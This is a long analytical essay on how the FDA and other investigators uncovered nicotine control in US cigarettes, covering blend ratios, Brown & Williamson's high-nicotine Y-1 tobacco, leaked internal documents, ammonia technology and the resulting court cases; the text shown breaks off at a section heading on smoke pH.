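Two of the nine patents on nicotine-like chemicals claimed that the new molecules had a tranquillising effect. Kessler did not at first understand why a cigarette company would want to make these chemicals. He later learned the reason from people who had worked on them.

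### Richmond

On their first company visit, FDA officials went to Philip Morris's plant in Richmond, Virginia. Company representatives told them that Philip Morris did not manipulate nicotine and that the ratio of tar to nicotine was fixed at 15 to 1, so nicotine always went down when tar did. That evening, several of the officials checked the ratios for the company's brands and found that one of the lighter brands was closer to 10 to 1.

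At a tar-to-nicotine ratio of 15 to 1, a cigarette that yields 6 mg of tar yields 0.4 mg of nicotine. At 10 to 1, it yields 0.6 mg, or 50% more.

The next day the officials asked for the formulas for these cigarettes. The company then acknowledged that the ratio could change, and the officials realized that Philip Morris got more nicotine into its lighter cigarettes by blending different types of leaf. According to Kessler, the industry's joint comments later confirmed that blending was one of the main ways it controlled nicotine levels.

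Anyone with the published ratings could have calculated the same ratio. The ratio alone would not have revealed the method, because filters can change it too, as Philip Morris said about Merit. But the officials could show the discrepancy to the cigarette's makers and ask them for the recipe.

### Y-1

Brown & Williamson grew a tobacco plant in Brazil called Y-1, whose leaf contained about 6% nicotine. The FDA knew that people had tried to breed high-nicotine plants, but the highest level it had heard of in flue-cured tobacco was 3.4%. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Followed Paper Trail in Hunt for Potent Tobacco* (1994) describes how the agency uncovered the project in about five weeks.

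Congress received a tip before the FDA did. On 14 April 1994, while the heads of the tobacco companies were testifying at a hearing chaired by Representative Henry Waxman, someone who claimed to have worked for Brown & Williamson called his office. The caller said that the company was growing genetically altered tobacco with less tar and more nicotine in South America and test-marketing it in the United States, and suggested asking Sandefur about it. Waxman never did, because his staff thought it too risky for him to ask a question whose answer they did not know.

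On 3 May, FDA investigators met Brown & Williamson officials in Macon, Georgia, and asked about breeding tobacco for its nicotine. The company denied that it had done "any breeding of tobacco for high or low nicotine levels", as Kessler quoted it in The Virginian-Pilot (1994). Its lawyer Kendrick Wells added that it might have given some money to university studies. The officials said breeding for more nicotine was not feasible because the American companies had agreed on limits for tobacco grown in the country.

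Ten days later, an informant told the team over a speakerphone to check the patents. Kessler later identified the informant as Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson. The newspaper describes the hint as so vague that nobody expected much, but Kessler remembered ten years later that Wigand had told them to look for patents on high-nicotine tobacco produced by breeding and genetic engineering.

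On 17 May an FDA librarian, Carol Knoth, found a reference to a Brazilian patent with no English summary. The full text arrived the next day, in Portuguese and barely legible, but the words for 6% nicotine or more were easy to make out. Brown & Williamson had filed the patent. The agency obtained two translations, one from an employee who spoke Portuguese. It also found an American application for the same plant. The patent office had not approved it, and the company had appealed, then dropped the appeal about a week before Kessler's first testimony in March.

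The patent did not show whether the company had grown the plant on a large scale or put it into a cigarette, and nobody at the FDA knew. One investigator spent weeks searching customs databases and paper records. On 1 June he found two invoices for a shipment on 21 September 1992 to Brown & Williamson from its Brazilian sister company, Souza Cruz Overseas. They referred to "your order Project Y-1" and covered more than half a million pounds of tobacco.

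Others on the team looked for the people named in the patent. On the evening of 25 May, two investigators went unannounced to the New Jersey home of Janis Bravo, a scientist at DNA Plant Technology, a biotechnology company that had worked on Y-1 under contract. She said that Y-1 already had its high-nicotine gene when her company started work on it, and that her job was to make the plant male-sterile. A male-sterile plant sets seed only if it receives pollen from another plant, which presumably makes it harder for competitors to obtain seeds. She also said that she had shipped seed, perhaps 10 pounds in one year, most of it to Brazil. American law banned nearly all exports of tobacco seed until 1991.

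James Chaplin, a plant breeder who had worked for the Department of Agriculture, said that he had developed the original high-nicotine seeds. He had grown experimental varieties on a farm near Wilson, North Carolina, under a contract with Brown & Williamson, but the plants did not stand up well in the field. He gave the investigators directions to the farm, where people remembered the project and said there had been a sign with "Y-1" on it. Hugh Hardison, who had grown the plants there, explained what had happened to a sister line, Y-2, by saying that it smelled like a dirty sock when smoked.

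Mitchell Zeller of the FDA said the investigators still had "no real proof that anything had ever been done with the stuff". Brown & Williamson provided the proof after it heard about the inquiries and asked for a meeting. On 17 June it told the agency that it had about 4 million pounds of Y-1 leaf in storage in the United States and had used Y-1 in five varieties of cigarettes (two of Viceroy, two of Richland, and Raleigh Lights King Size). Kessler later put the American stock at between 3.5 and 4 million pounds, with more in Brazil. He told Congress about Y-1 on 21 June.

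Two days later, Sandefur complained to the same subcommittee that Kessler had created a misleading impression, because the FDA had never asked about Y-1 at the meeting in May. Zeller replied that the questions had given the company ample opportunity to mention it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Tobacco Witness Gets Immunity, Sources Say* (1997). The company also claimed that the FDA had already known about Y-1 and held back its questions to accuse the company of concealment, which the agency denied. Brown & Williamson could defend its statement about feasibility, since the limits applied to tobacco grown in the United States and the crop was in Brazil. But its denial of "any breeding" was false if Kessler quoted it correctly, because Chaplin had grown experimental lines for the company in North Carolina.

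DNA Plant Technology also objected to Kessler's account, saying that he had distorted its role, and sent him a confidential letter, according to BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994). David Evans, a vice president of the company, told the *Los Angeles Times* that Brown & Williamson had come to it with an existing line of tobacco that it wanted protected. He said the company's job was to make the plant seedless, and that it had hoped to help produce a safer, low-tar tobacco. Kessler had told Congress that company officials said Brown & Williamson had permitted them to say that Y-1 was never commercialised. Evans disputed this, saying he had told the FDA only that Y-1 was never commercialised "as far as we knew".

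Bravo and Chaplin's accounts support Evans on the science. Kessler called Y-1 genetically engineered, but the high nicotine seems to have come from Chaplin's conventional breeding, and the contractor's laboratory work made the plant sterile. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accuses Company of High-Nicotine Plot* (1998) reports that the Justice Department charged DNA Plant Technology with conspiring to export tobacco seeds illegally under a 1983 contract to grow and improve high-nicotine lines. The government said that employees of both companies had smuggled seeds abroad in their luggage or on their persons, and that DNA Plant Technology had knowingly concealed the contract and the exports from the FDA. DNA Plant Technology said that it was cooperating and that the contract had ended in 1994. According to the Minnesota Daily, it pleaded guilty in January 1998. Evans had said in 1994 that the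 company broke no federal laws in shipping seeds. The plea is good evidence of how the seeds left the country, but it does not establish what the leaf was for.

Brown & Williamson said in 1998 that there had been "nothing secretive" about Y-1. This is partly fair, since a company that wants to keep a plant completely secret doesn't patent it. The company also said it had never meant to raise the nicotine in its commercial cigarettes and had hoped to lower tar without automatically lowering nicotine. A July 1985 memo, which Kessler did not recall the company giving the FDA, supports this description of the design. It contains an analysis of test cigarettes made with Y-1, whose tar-to-nicotine ratios were 25% to 30% lower than those of the corresponding styles of Merit.

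The company and the FDA largely agreed that Y-1 let a cigarette maker cut the tar and keep the nicotine. They disagreed about why a maker would want to keep the nicotine. Sandefur said it was for flavour, while Kessler said smokers needed an adequate dose. Neither the patent nor the invoices could show who was right.

### What a chemist with a pack of Richlands could have found

Suppose a chemist had bought one of the five varieties in 1993 and measured the nicotine in the whole rod of tobacco. If Y-1 made up a tenth of the blend, replacing upper-stalk flue-cured leaf (the real proportion may have been different), it would have raised the nicotine content by about 0.27 percentage points, based on the 3.26% that Spears published for that leaf. The total would have looked ordinary because, as with Merit, a blender could get an increase of that size from ordinary leaf.

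The chemist could also have sorted the shreds of tobacco and tested them separately, as Brown & Williamson's chemists did with Philip Morris's reconstituted sheet. A shred of flue-cured leaf with 6% nicotine would have been remarkable, but it might still have been ordinary leaf enriched in a factory, since the patents included ways of raising flue-cured leaf to 4.83% and a blend to 5.2%. Washing tobacco removes more than nicotine, so a careful chemist could perhaps have ruled that process out and concluded that the maker had an unusually strong variety of leaf.

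That would have been a considerable discovery, but it is hard to see how it could have led anyone to the rest of the story. Genetic tests would have needed a sample of Y-1 for comparison, and Brown & Williamson controlled the supply. Nothing in the pack would have revealed the Brazilian farms, the stored leaf or the smuggled seeds. The chemist would also have needed to pick the right five cigarette varieties from the many the company made, when no one outside it had a reason to single them out.

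The smoking machine would not have helped much either. It might have shown a low ratio of tar to nicotine, but Philip Morris had reached a ratio of about 10 to 1 in one of its brands by blending ordinary leaf.

A search of the world's patents would have revealed more than chemical tests, since the Brazilian patent was already on file when Wigand gave his hint. But before then the FDA had spent months studying cigarette patents without finding it.

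### Former employees

Wigand was one of several people from inside the industry who talked to the FDA in confidence. Some were so nervous that Kessler knew them only by code names when he interviewed them. He said they were afraid of what the companies might do. Brown & Williamson later sued Wigand for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and dropped the suit as part of the industry's proposed 1997 settlement.

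Kessler would not treat any informant as reliable until the agency could corroborate what the person said. Wigand's account of Y-1 met this standard well, because the patent and the invoices existed independently of him. Wigand was also one of the first people to tell Kessler that ammonia was used to free nicotine, and the agency later received the company's handbook for leaf blenders.

The agency could also check part of what Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele told it. They had worked for Philip Morris in the early 1980s and found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard test of whether a drug is likely to be addictive. They said the company had stopped them from publishing. Herbert Barry, who edited the journal they had submitted the work to, gave the FDA information showing that Philip Morris had made them withdraw their manuscripts, and the agency later obtained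 the manuscripts.

DeNoble and Mele also explained the patents on nicotine-like chemicals. Philip Morris wanted a molecule that could replace nicotine in cigarettes without its adverse effects on the heart, and part of the two scientists' work was to find substitutes that were equally reinforcing. The patents made the chemistry public, but the purpose of the research was hard to see from them. That purpose fits badly with the claim that nicotine was in cigarettes for taste, since nobody would need to test whether rats press a lever to get a flavouring.

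In 1996 two more former Philip Morris scientists went on the record. One was William Farone, the company's director of applied research in the late 1970s and early 1980s, who gave the FDA a signed statement on how makers control nicotine and tar. In conversations with the agency, he said the industry had established that smokers need a minimum level of nicotine and had spent decades trying to lower tar while keeping nicotine up. Makers did this by changing the blend or the construction of the cigarette, including filters designed for a predetermined ratio of nicotine to tar.

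Ian Uydess, a research scientist, told the agency in a declaration signed under penalty of perjury that nicotine was an important consideration when Philip Morris designed, developed and manufactured cigarettes. He said that when the company developed a new blend, it used its tobacco stocks much as a scientist uses a chemical stockroom. He also described research in Cologne, Germany, in which the company recorded smokers' brain waves.

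The two accounts contradicted the company's public position. Campbell had told Congress in 1994 that Philip Morris did not manipulate nicotine. When the *New York Times* reported on the company's secret nicotine research in 1995, Philip Morris replied that it had never used the results to develop products for sale. Waxman disputed this in a speech in the Congressional Record (1995). He also complained that he had asked Philip Morris on 29 June 1994 for its documents on nicotine manipulation, and that more than a year later it had refused to provide nearly all of them.

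The two scientists could have been wrong or out of date. Farone's inside knowledge ended about a decade before the investigation, and Kessler trusted Uydess partly because he seemed careful to discuss only what he knew. The supporting evidence was also weaker than the evidence for Y-1. Kessler said that company documents corroborated Farone and that Uydess's statements were consistent with other sources, which is weaker support than finding an invoice that someone has told you to look for. But both men put their names to detailed claims that Philip Morris was in a good position to refute. Kessler said in 2004 that he knew of no inaccuracies in Farone's information and of nothing false in Uydess's. He was a witness for the government in its case against the company, so he was not neutral, but by then the statements had been public for eight years.

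### ABC and the "spiking" story

On the day the FDA began its formal investigation, the ABC television programme *Day One* reported that cigarette makers manipulated nicotine. *What Do the Recent Revelations Mean for Tobacco Control?*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, says that the producers Walt Bogdanich and Keith Summa had worked on the story for a year and that a second part followed on 7 March. It also says that the coming broadcast prompted Kessler's letter of 25 February, which announced that the FDA would consider regulating tobacco. Kessler remembered the letter as a response to petitions. Both accounts could be true, since he may have been responding to the petitions but chosen when to send the letter because of the broadcast.

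ABC said that cigarette makers "spiked" their products with extra nicotine. The companies replied that they only put back nicotine they had removed while making reconstituted tobacco sheet. Philip Morris sued ABC for libel. In August 1995 the network settled and apologised for reporting that Philip Morris and Reynolds added significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources. It did not withdraw its broader claim that the industry controlled nicotine levels. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on either claim.

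The mistake was easy to make because a cigarette factory does extract nicotine and return it, a supplier did advertise sheet with as much nicotine as the customer wanted, and 13 of the patents on Kessler's charts were for adding nicotine to some part of the cigarette. Two pharmacologists whom the FDA consulted, Neal Benowitz and Jack Henningfield, found the idea plausible too. Their July 1994 paper, *Establishing a Nicotine Threshold for Addiction*, cited the broadcast and described one method of manipulation as removing nicotine from tobacco and adding it back in controlled amounts, using tobacco extracts that contain nicotine.

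Public records also gave a skewed picture of how makers would control nicotine. Companies patent new processes, but nobody patents the choice of leaves from higher up the plant, which was the method that mattered most in Merit. Someone trying to work out the industry's methods from its patents would therefore learn a lot about sprays and solvents and very little about leaf blending. Wrather and Spears had both described blending in public years before, but it made a less striking story than spiking.

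Kessler's testimony on 25 March drew on many of the same clues as the broadcast, including the supplier's advertisement and the patents on adding nicotine, but he was more careful than ABC about what they proved. Unlike ABC, he also had a way to find out which method the companies used, because his officials could ask Philip Morris for its formulas.

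## What the companies' internal documents showed

Blend formulas showed the FDA how Philip Morris had made the tobacco in its lighter cigarettes richer in nicotine, but not why. The best evidence of the reasons was in papers that employees had written for one another. At the start of 1994, nearly all of these papers were still in company files or with company lawyers.

### How the papers came out

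The first large set of documents came from Merrill Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville, Kentucky, law firm that was sorting Brown & Williamson's files for use in lawsuits. Williams secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In 1994 the copies reached Congress and the press, and someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson called the papers stolen and sued to get them back from the university. The company lost, and the university's library put the papers online in July 1995.

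That same month, Waxman read extracts from Philip Morris's research papers on the floor of the House of Representatives, where members cannot be sued for what they say. The papers then appeared in the public Congressional Record (1995). In August the FDA published its provisional finding and put the evidence for it in a docket, a public file open to comment. The agency received over 700,000 comments, more than it had ever received on any other subject, according to O'Connor (2000) in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*.

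The largest release came from a lawsuit that Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota filed against the companies in August 1994 over the cost of treating smokers. Each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant papers, and the state's lawyers used this rule to obtain millions of pages. The case settled in May 1998, before a verdict, and the settlement opened the store of documents in Minneapolis to the public. Later that year, a settlement with 46 states required the companies to put their papers online, and the university in San Francisco built a searchable archive from them. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* puts the total released through litigation at over 47 million pages.

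The documents are too numerous to read in full, so researchers use snowball searching. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* describes a typical search, which began with the phrase "Americans with Disabilities Act". When the researchers found a relevant document, they used Bates numbers, which lawyers stamp in sequence on every page they hand over, to find the documents numbered just before and after it. They then searched for the people, organisations and lawsuits mentioned in these documents, and repeated the process until they found nothing new. This produced about 5,300 documents, many of them irrelevant.

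### Nicotine as the product

William Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris's research centre in Richmond, wrote the best-known of these papers in 1972. It summarised for his employer a conference on why people smoke that he had taken part in that January. A research council funded by the companies had sponsored the conference. Dunn reported that most of those present considered nicotine the active ingredient of smoke, and he suggested that his colleagues think of nicotine as the product and everything else as packaging. "Think of the cigarette as a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine," he wrote. He described the pack as a container for a day's supply and a puff of smoke as the vehicle for the nicotine.

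Dunn had thought about the legal risk of such language. In February 1969 he wrote a memo, quoted in SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Scientist William Dunn*, supporting a colleague's research ideas. He asked whether the company really wanted to "tout cigarette smoke as a drug". He answered that it was one, "of course", but that there were "dangerous F.D.A. implications" if the idea became known outside the company.

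Claude Teague, assistant director of research at Reynolds, reached a similar view within months of the conference. In *Research Planning Memorandum on the Nature of the Tobacco Business*, dated 14 April 1972, he described the tobacco industry as a "highly ritualized and stylized segment" of the pharmaceutical industry (Teague 1972).

Dunn's job was to study why people smoke, so he had a professional interest in nicotine being important, and his 1969 memo was partly about getting research money. His 1972 paper also passed on the opinions of outside scientists, and he published the conference proceedings as a book the next year. The "dispenser" passage therefore shouldn't be treated as a decision by Philip Morris. But Teague, who had a different job at a competing company, separately described the business as selling a drug, which makes Dunn's view harder to dismiss. Neither paper describes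 a particular cigarette, so they are good evidence of what senior researchers believed but weak evidence of how the companies made Marlboro or Winston.

### The search for a better ratio

The papers that Waxman put on record come closer to product design and concern the ratio of nicotine to tar in smoke. Spears had told Congress that nicotine simply follows tar. On 31 July 1995, Waxman read out extracts from 1970 to 1979 in which Philip Morris researchers tried to vary nicotine independently of tar (Waxman 1995, *Tobacco and America's Youth*).

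In December 1970 Dunn and P. A. Eichorn described a plan to reduce Marlboro's tar in steps by filtration and raise its nicotine in steps by adding a nicotine salt. A panel of 150 volunteers would smoke each version for several days. In September 1971 the researchers put the typical nicotine-to-tar ratio of natural leaf at 0.07, and they aimed to find the best ratio for low-yield cigarettes the following year. In 1972 they planned to mail test cigarettes to smokers around the country once they had successful models, and they designed a separate three-stage study to find the best combination of nicotine and menthol.

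The annual report for 1974 announced a success. A low-yield cigarette with a ratio of 0.12 had matched Marlboro in both acceptability and strength, which no earlier cigarette in that range had done. The researchers then wanted to know whether the nicotine was responsible. They planned three cigarettes that all yielded 10 mg of tar, with ratios of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13, and a Marlboro for comparison. In October 1975 they reported that smokers liked the cigarette with a moderate amount of added nicotine as much as Marlboro, and more than one whose nicotine had fallen in proportion to its tar. (Waxman told the House that the 1974 breakthrough came at about 0.10. That figure fits the follow-up better.)

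Philip Morris therefore did add nicotine from an outside source to cigarettes that hundreds of people smoked, although these were test cigarettes, not the "spiked" brands of the ABC broadcast. A researcher, T. R. Schori, used the disputed word "manipulated" in May 1974, when he wrote that his group had "systematically manipulated tar and nicotine parameters". The experiments do not establish why smokers preferred more nicotine, because "acceptability" measures how much people like a cigarette, and they might like it for its taste or for its effect on the brain.

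Philip Morris said that the research had never been used in the cigarettes it sold. Waxman checked this against the FTC's ratings, which then came from the Commission's own tests of 100 cigarettes per variety, bought in 50 places. His main example was the regular-length Benson & Hedges filter cigarette.

| Year | Tar (mg) | Nicotine (mg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 21 | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| 1978 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
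| 1981 | about 0.6 (calculated) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1983 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In 1984 and 1985 the ratio was 0.07 again, and then the cigarette disappeared from the ratings. Waxman argued that filtration could not explain the high ratios, because the cigarette had just as little tar in 1978, 1984 and 1985, when its ratio was natural. Lynn Kozlowski, an expert on low-tar cigarettes at Penn State University, calculated for him that the odds of random variation producing the rise were less than 1 in 100,000.

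Waxman's statement that the evidence appeared to prove deliberate manipulation "beyond a reasonable doubt" seems too strong for Benson & Hedges. Kozlowski's calculation makes it very likely that something about the cigarette changed, but does not show why. The researchers had found their best ratio for a cigarette with 10 mg of tar, and this cigarette had less than a tenth of that. Its machine-measured nicotine rose by only 0.04 mg from 1978 to 1983. If Philip Morris had found a ratio that sold cigarettes, it is odd that the company abandoned it a year later, for reasons Waxman could not discover.

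His second example, Merit Ultra Light, is better. It came out in 1981 with a nicotine-to-tar ratio of 0.11 and still had 0.10 from 1988 to 1993, although by then the makers were supplying the figures themselves. The FDA's laboratory also found higher-nicotine tobacco in the lighter Merits. In December 1978 Dunn's group noticed that competitors' low-yield brands delivered more nicotine than expected, and suspected that they used high-nicotine blends. Notes from February 1979 mention a "recurring expression of concern" about low ratios in Philip Morris's own products. So the company had probably not applied the research widely by then, but it had a commercial reason to start.

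### Brown & Williamson's ammonia handbook

In 1991 Brown & Williamson produced a 54-page handbook called *Root Technology* to teach its leaf blenders and product developers how ammonia works in tobacco. "Root" was the company's term for adding chemicals that release ammonia. Freedman obtained a copy for the *Wall Street Journal* in 1995, after Kessler had quoted a few lines of it without naming the company.

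The handbook explains how ammonia frees nicotine from its salts. Free nicotine adds to "impact", the sensation a smoker gets from a puff, which is why the handbook calls ammonia an "impact booster". It also associates free nicotine with smokers reporting more satisfaction.

The handbook is stronger evidence than Dunn's paper because it was a manual for the people who designed the blends and covered products already on sale, whereas Dunn was trying to persuade people. According to the handbook, Brown & Williamson added ammonia-releasing chemicals to "almost all" its non-menthol brands. It also reported that Lorillard had for years applied the ammonia salt DAP directly to leaf, that American Tobacco used it in the sheet in some new brands, and that Liggett was the only large company that appeared not to use the technology. The information about competitors is second-hand and may be wrong in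 places.

"Impact" and "satisfaction" are also ambiguous. FDA officials told Freedman that such words were industry euphemisms for the effects of nicotine. Neal Benowitz, the nicotine researcher, said that faster absorption makes nicotine more reinforcing. But a blender could also use "impact" to mean the feel of smoke in the throat, and the handbook lists better taste and less irritation among the benefits of ammonia.

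### How ammonia got into Marlboro

The handbook's writers did not know whether ammonia had changed Marlboro's taste by design or by accident. In *The secret and soul of Marlboro*, Stevenson and Proctor (2008) tried to answer this using Philip Morris's internal documents, which Brown & Williamson had never seen.

In Stevenson and Proctor's account, Philip Morris was using ammonia in its reconstituted sheet before it became interested in ammonia's effect on nicotine. By the early 1960s its scientists were analysing how the sheet affected Marlboro, and they discovered that ammonia could "freebase" the nicotine in the smoke. This let the company make cigarettes that yielded less tar and nicotine when measured by machine but still had enough kick to keep smokers satisfied, by which Stevenson and Proctor mean addicted. Marlboro's sales then led the other companies to look for its secret.

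Other documents support the first half of this account. According to *History of Ammonia Technology*, Philip Morris put DAP into its sheet to make it stronger, as the two former employees told Freedman. SourceWatch's *Nicotine manipulation* quotes a British American Tobacco document that traces DAP to the early 1960s, when Philip Morris patented it for this purpose.

The sources differ about what Philip Morris found next. SourceWatch describes an accidental discovery that DAP improved the taste and flavour of the smoke, and *History of Ammonia Technology* reports that the sheet shifted the taste of the blend strongly towards burley. Stevenson and Proctor focus on free nicotine. Both could be true, because the same chemical reaction changes taste and nicotine, and a company that liked the result had no need to separate the two effects. Of the three sources, only Stevenson and Proctor worked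 from Philip Morris's side of the story, which gives their account considerable weight, but Proctor has testified against cigarette companies as an expert witness, so he is not neutral.

They also argue that Philip Morris later used ammonia's many other purposes as a defence. Companies did use ammonia for other purposes, including bringing out flavours, expanding leaf and even removing nicotine. *History of Ammonia Technology* notes that Philip Morris used ammonium carbonate to help remove nicotine for its "de-nic" brands, and that their blend ended up with twice as much ammonia as Marlboro's. A chemist who measured only ammonia would have thought nicotine manipulation more likely in the de-nic brands, which had almost no nicotine, than in Marlboro.

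### What the companies replied

The companies rarely claimed that the documents were forged. They usually said that readers had misunderstood them.

The companies' most common explanation was taste. After FDA officials asked Brown & Williamson about DAP, its law firm King & Spalding wrote in June 1994 that the additive's main purpose was to increase flavour, reduce irritation and improve body. The firm admitted that DAP also increased nicotine delivery, but called this "an incidental effect". In October 1995, when Freedman asked about the handbook, the company said that ammonia did not increase the amount of nicotine a smoker absorbed. Both statements can be true if the extra nicotine reaches the smoke but not the blood, though the company did not explain them that way. The "incidental" claim is hard to reconcile with Brown & Williamson's own 1992 report on Marlboro, which lists the transfer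 of free nicotine among ammonia's "key desirables".

Reynolds said that its ammonia compounds were "processing agents" and not additives, because nearly all the ammonia had reacted with the tobacco before anyone lit the cigarette. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco witness says ammonia just for taste* reports that Reynolds researcher David Townsend testified in the Minnesota trial that ammonia reacts with sugars to form flavourful compounds. The chemistry is right, and Brown & Williamson's chemists had found the same reaction. But ammonia's effect on flavour leaves open whether a company also wanted its effect on nicotine.

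A third reply was that a document gave one employee's opinion. The clearest test of this is a 15-page Philip Morris draft about a proposed "safer" cigarette, code-named Table. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Alix M. Freedman* reproduces part of the draft, which cites data from as late as 1992. The draft describes nicotine as the primary reason people smoke and groups cigarettes with patches, inhalers and chewing gum as "nicotine delivery devices". Steven Parrish, the company's chief spokesman, said that a non-scientist had written it and that it did not reflect the company's views.

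Barbara Reuter, who signed the cover of the Philip Morris document, worked in manufacturing operations, and the cover is marked as a first draft. Someone familiar with the project said that nobody had asked her to explain how nicotine works and that she never presented this material to senior management. The draft therefore does not establish what Philip Morris's leaders thought. It may be better evidence of ordinary opinion inside the company, since a manager with no scientific training wrote about nicotine in a business proposal as if the information were common knowledge.

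Some of Philip Morris's private papers were consistent with its public position. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes slides from 1995 that call nicotine "but one of the determinants of smoking behavior", along with biological, psychological and social factors. An internal position statement from 1996 noted that nicotine replacement products often failed to substitute for cigarettes. By then the company was fighting the FDA and a string of lawsuits, and its staff knew that outsiders might one day read what they wrote, so these papers deserve less weight than a candid memo from 1972. But quoting only the candid memos would make the company's scientists look more united than they were.

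### How the FDA used the documents

The FDA found intent in 1996 on three grounds, and only the third, the makers' own statements, research and actions, depended on the internal documents. The other two were that addiction was foreseeable, supported mostly by published science, and that people smoke mainly for nicotine, supported by surveys and experiments. Those two grounds would have remained even if every internal memo had been misleading.

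Of the three kinds of evidence it considered, FDA put most of its effort into the cigarette makers' statements, research and actions. According to the contents pages of its determination, these take up about 250 pages, compared with about 120 for foreseeable effects and about 40 for actual use. The 250 pages cover Philip Morris's senior researchers, Teague's memoranda, Project Table, Wigand's sworn deposition and even Reynolds's legal briefs. In about 30 of those pages, FDA answers objections to its reading of particular Philip Morris statements and projects.

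The FDA made this effort partly because it had to explain why it was changing its position. For decades it had said that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. It now argued that the evidence had changed since 1980, and it listed new evidence of manufacturers' intent among the changes. The agency also used the documents to answer the claim that manufacturers were merely giving smokers what they liked. It replied that satisfying smokers' preferences required controlling nicotine, because smokers mainly wanted the drug's effect.

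### What the courts decided

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the companies argued that "intended" in the drug law refers only to the claims a seller makes for a product. On that reading, internal memos would be irrelevant. The Court wrote "We need not resolve this question" and ruled 5 to 4 that, even if the FDA was right about intent, Congress had not given it authority over tobacco.

The FDA's evidence of harm counted against its claim that it could regulate cigarettes. The law requires drugs and devices to be safe for their intended use. The agency had found that cigarettes killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it would have had to ban them. But Congress had passed several laws, such as the one requiring warning labels, that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant the FDA to regulate cigarettes. So the Court did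 not decide whether nicotine is addictive, whether the makers controlled it, or what the documents meant.

A second federal case did depend on the documents. In 1999 the Justice Department sued the companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which lets the government sue groups that commit a pattern of crimes such as fraud. The main question was whether the companies had knowingly deceived the public, so their private writings were direct evidence. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington (no relation to David Kessler), heard the case without a jury. Witnesses gave much of their testimony in writing, including the pharmacologist Jack Henningfield in *Written Direct Examination of Jack E. Henningfield, Ph.D.*

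In August 2006 the judge ruled against the major companies. She found, among other things, that they had falsely denied that they controlled nicotine delivery to create and sustain addiction. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on liability and most of the remedies in May 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, so the 2009 decision adds less independent support for those findings than it may seem to.

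This is the strongest official finding about design intent, because a judge reached it after a long trial in which the companies could cross-examine witnesses and call their own. But the case was about fraud. The judge did not rule that setting nicotine levels was illegal in itself, and the companies' liability did not depend on how much extra nicotine smokers got from ammonia.

The court ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which appeared in American newspapers in 2017 after years of argument over the wording. The companies say in these statements that they designed cigarettes with enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and they list ways of controlling its delivery, including filters, paper and the blend. They also list ammonia, but say it is added to make the cigarette taste less harsh, which is close to what they had said all along.

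### What the archives leave out

A searcher who types "ammonia" into an archive will miss documents that use a code. Proctor (2015), in *Projects Lolita, Cosmic, Scum, Virile Female, etc*, found that Philip Morris alone had produced hundreds of project names. *A Guide to Deciphering the Internal Codes* describes a system that Brown & Williamson adopted for projects that needed secrecy. The company's 1993 list has 316 codes, and ammonia technology is project 491. Informal terms matter too. The research for *Smuggling as the "key to a combined market"* required searching British American Tobacco's files for phrases such as "duty not paid".

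Some documents reached the archives late or not at all. American law lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and the tobacco companies claimed this privilege for many documents, including scientific ones. The judge in the Minnesota case decided that they had abused it, and in April 1998 a House committee published about 39,000 of the disputed documents. Others may no longer exist. Kendrick Wells, the Brown & Williamson lawyer who later met the FDA about Y-1, wrote in January 1985 that he had suggested clearing certain research documents out of the files as "deadwood" and sending them to England. His memo does not establish that anyone did so. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* cites the industry's history of destroying documents as a reason to think that the paper's own findings understate what happened.

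The famous documents can make the companies look worse than the full archive would, because the lawyers and politicians who publicized them were looking for damaging ones. If only one page in 100,000 contained a careless remark that sounded like a confession, an archive of 47 million pages would hold 470 of them, enough to fill a book. Selective quotation can also leave out half of a document's argument. Freedman quoted a 1974 Philip Morris paper that recommended keeping the FTC's smoking-machine test because "It gives low ratings." Parrish replied that the test was useful for comparing brands, and Freedman confirmed that the paper stressed this too.

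Readers can guard against selection bias by checking who received a paper and what happened next. For instance, the 1975 report on nicotine ratios went to Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's vice president for research, so it was more than a junior scientist's private idea.

It is harder to trace a proposal to a product on sale. The group working on Table broke up in late 1992, and three years later the cigarette was, in one insider's words, "neither dead nor ready for introduction". The FDA could trace Y-1 from the plan to the cigarettes because it had invoices and the company's admission. Often no such records are found. Freedman had the Brown & Williamson handbook on ammonia and a January 1993 memo reporting that the company had reformulated Richland and Viceroy 100s the year before, but she could not establish whether the changes included adding ammonia.

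## Whether ammonia changes how much nicotine smokers get

Brown & Williamson taught blenders in its handbook that ammonia frees nicotine and gives a puff more impact, and the companies that copied Marlboro acted on the same belief. Chemists have shown that enough ammonia does free nicotine in smoke, but when researchers gave smokers cigarettes with different amounts of ammonia, they found about the same amount of nicotine in the smokers' blood.

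### From pH to free nicotine

In water, the free-base share of nicotine depends on the pH:

free-base share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pKa − pH))

A chemical's pKa is the pH at which half of its molecules carry an extra proton. Nicotine has two pKa values because it can pick up two protons. *The Physicochemical Principles Governing Nicotine Delivery from Oral Nicotine Pouches* gives them as about 3.1 and 8.0. Only the 8.0 value matters here, because smoke is not acidic enough for much of its nicotine to carry both protons.

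At pH 6 the formula gives 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. At pH 6.5 it gives 1 / (1 + 31.6), or about 3%, and at pH 7 it gives 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. Going from pH 6 to pH 7 makes about nine times as much nicotine free, though more than 90% of the nicotine still carries a proton. In this range, a pH rise of only 0.3 roughly doubles the free share.

### Why smoke pH is hard to measure

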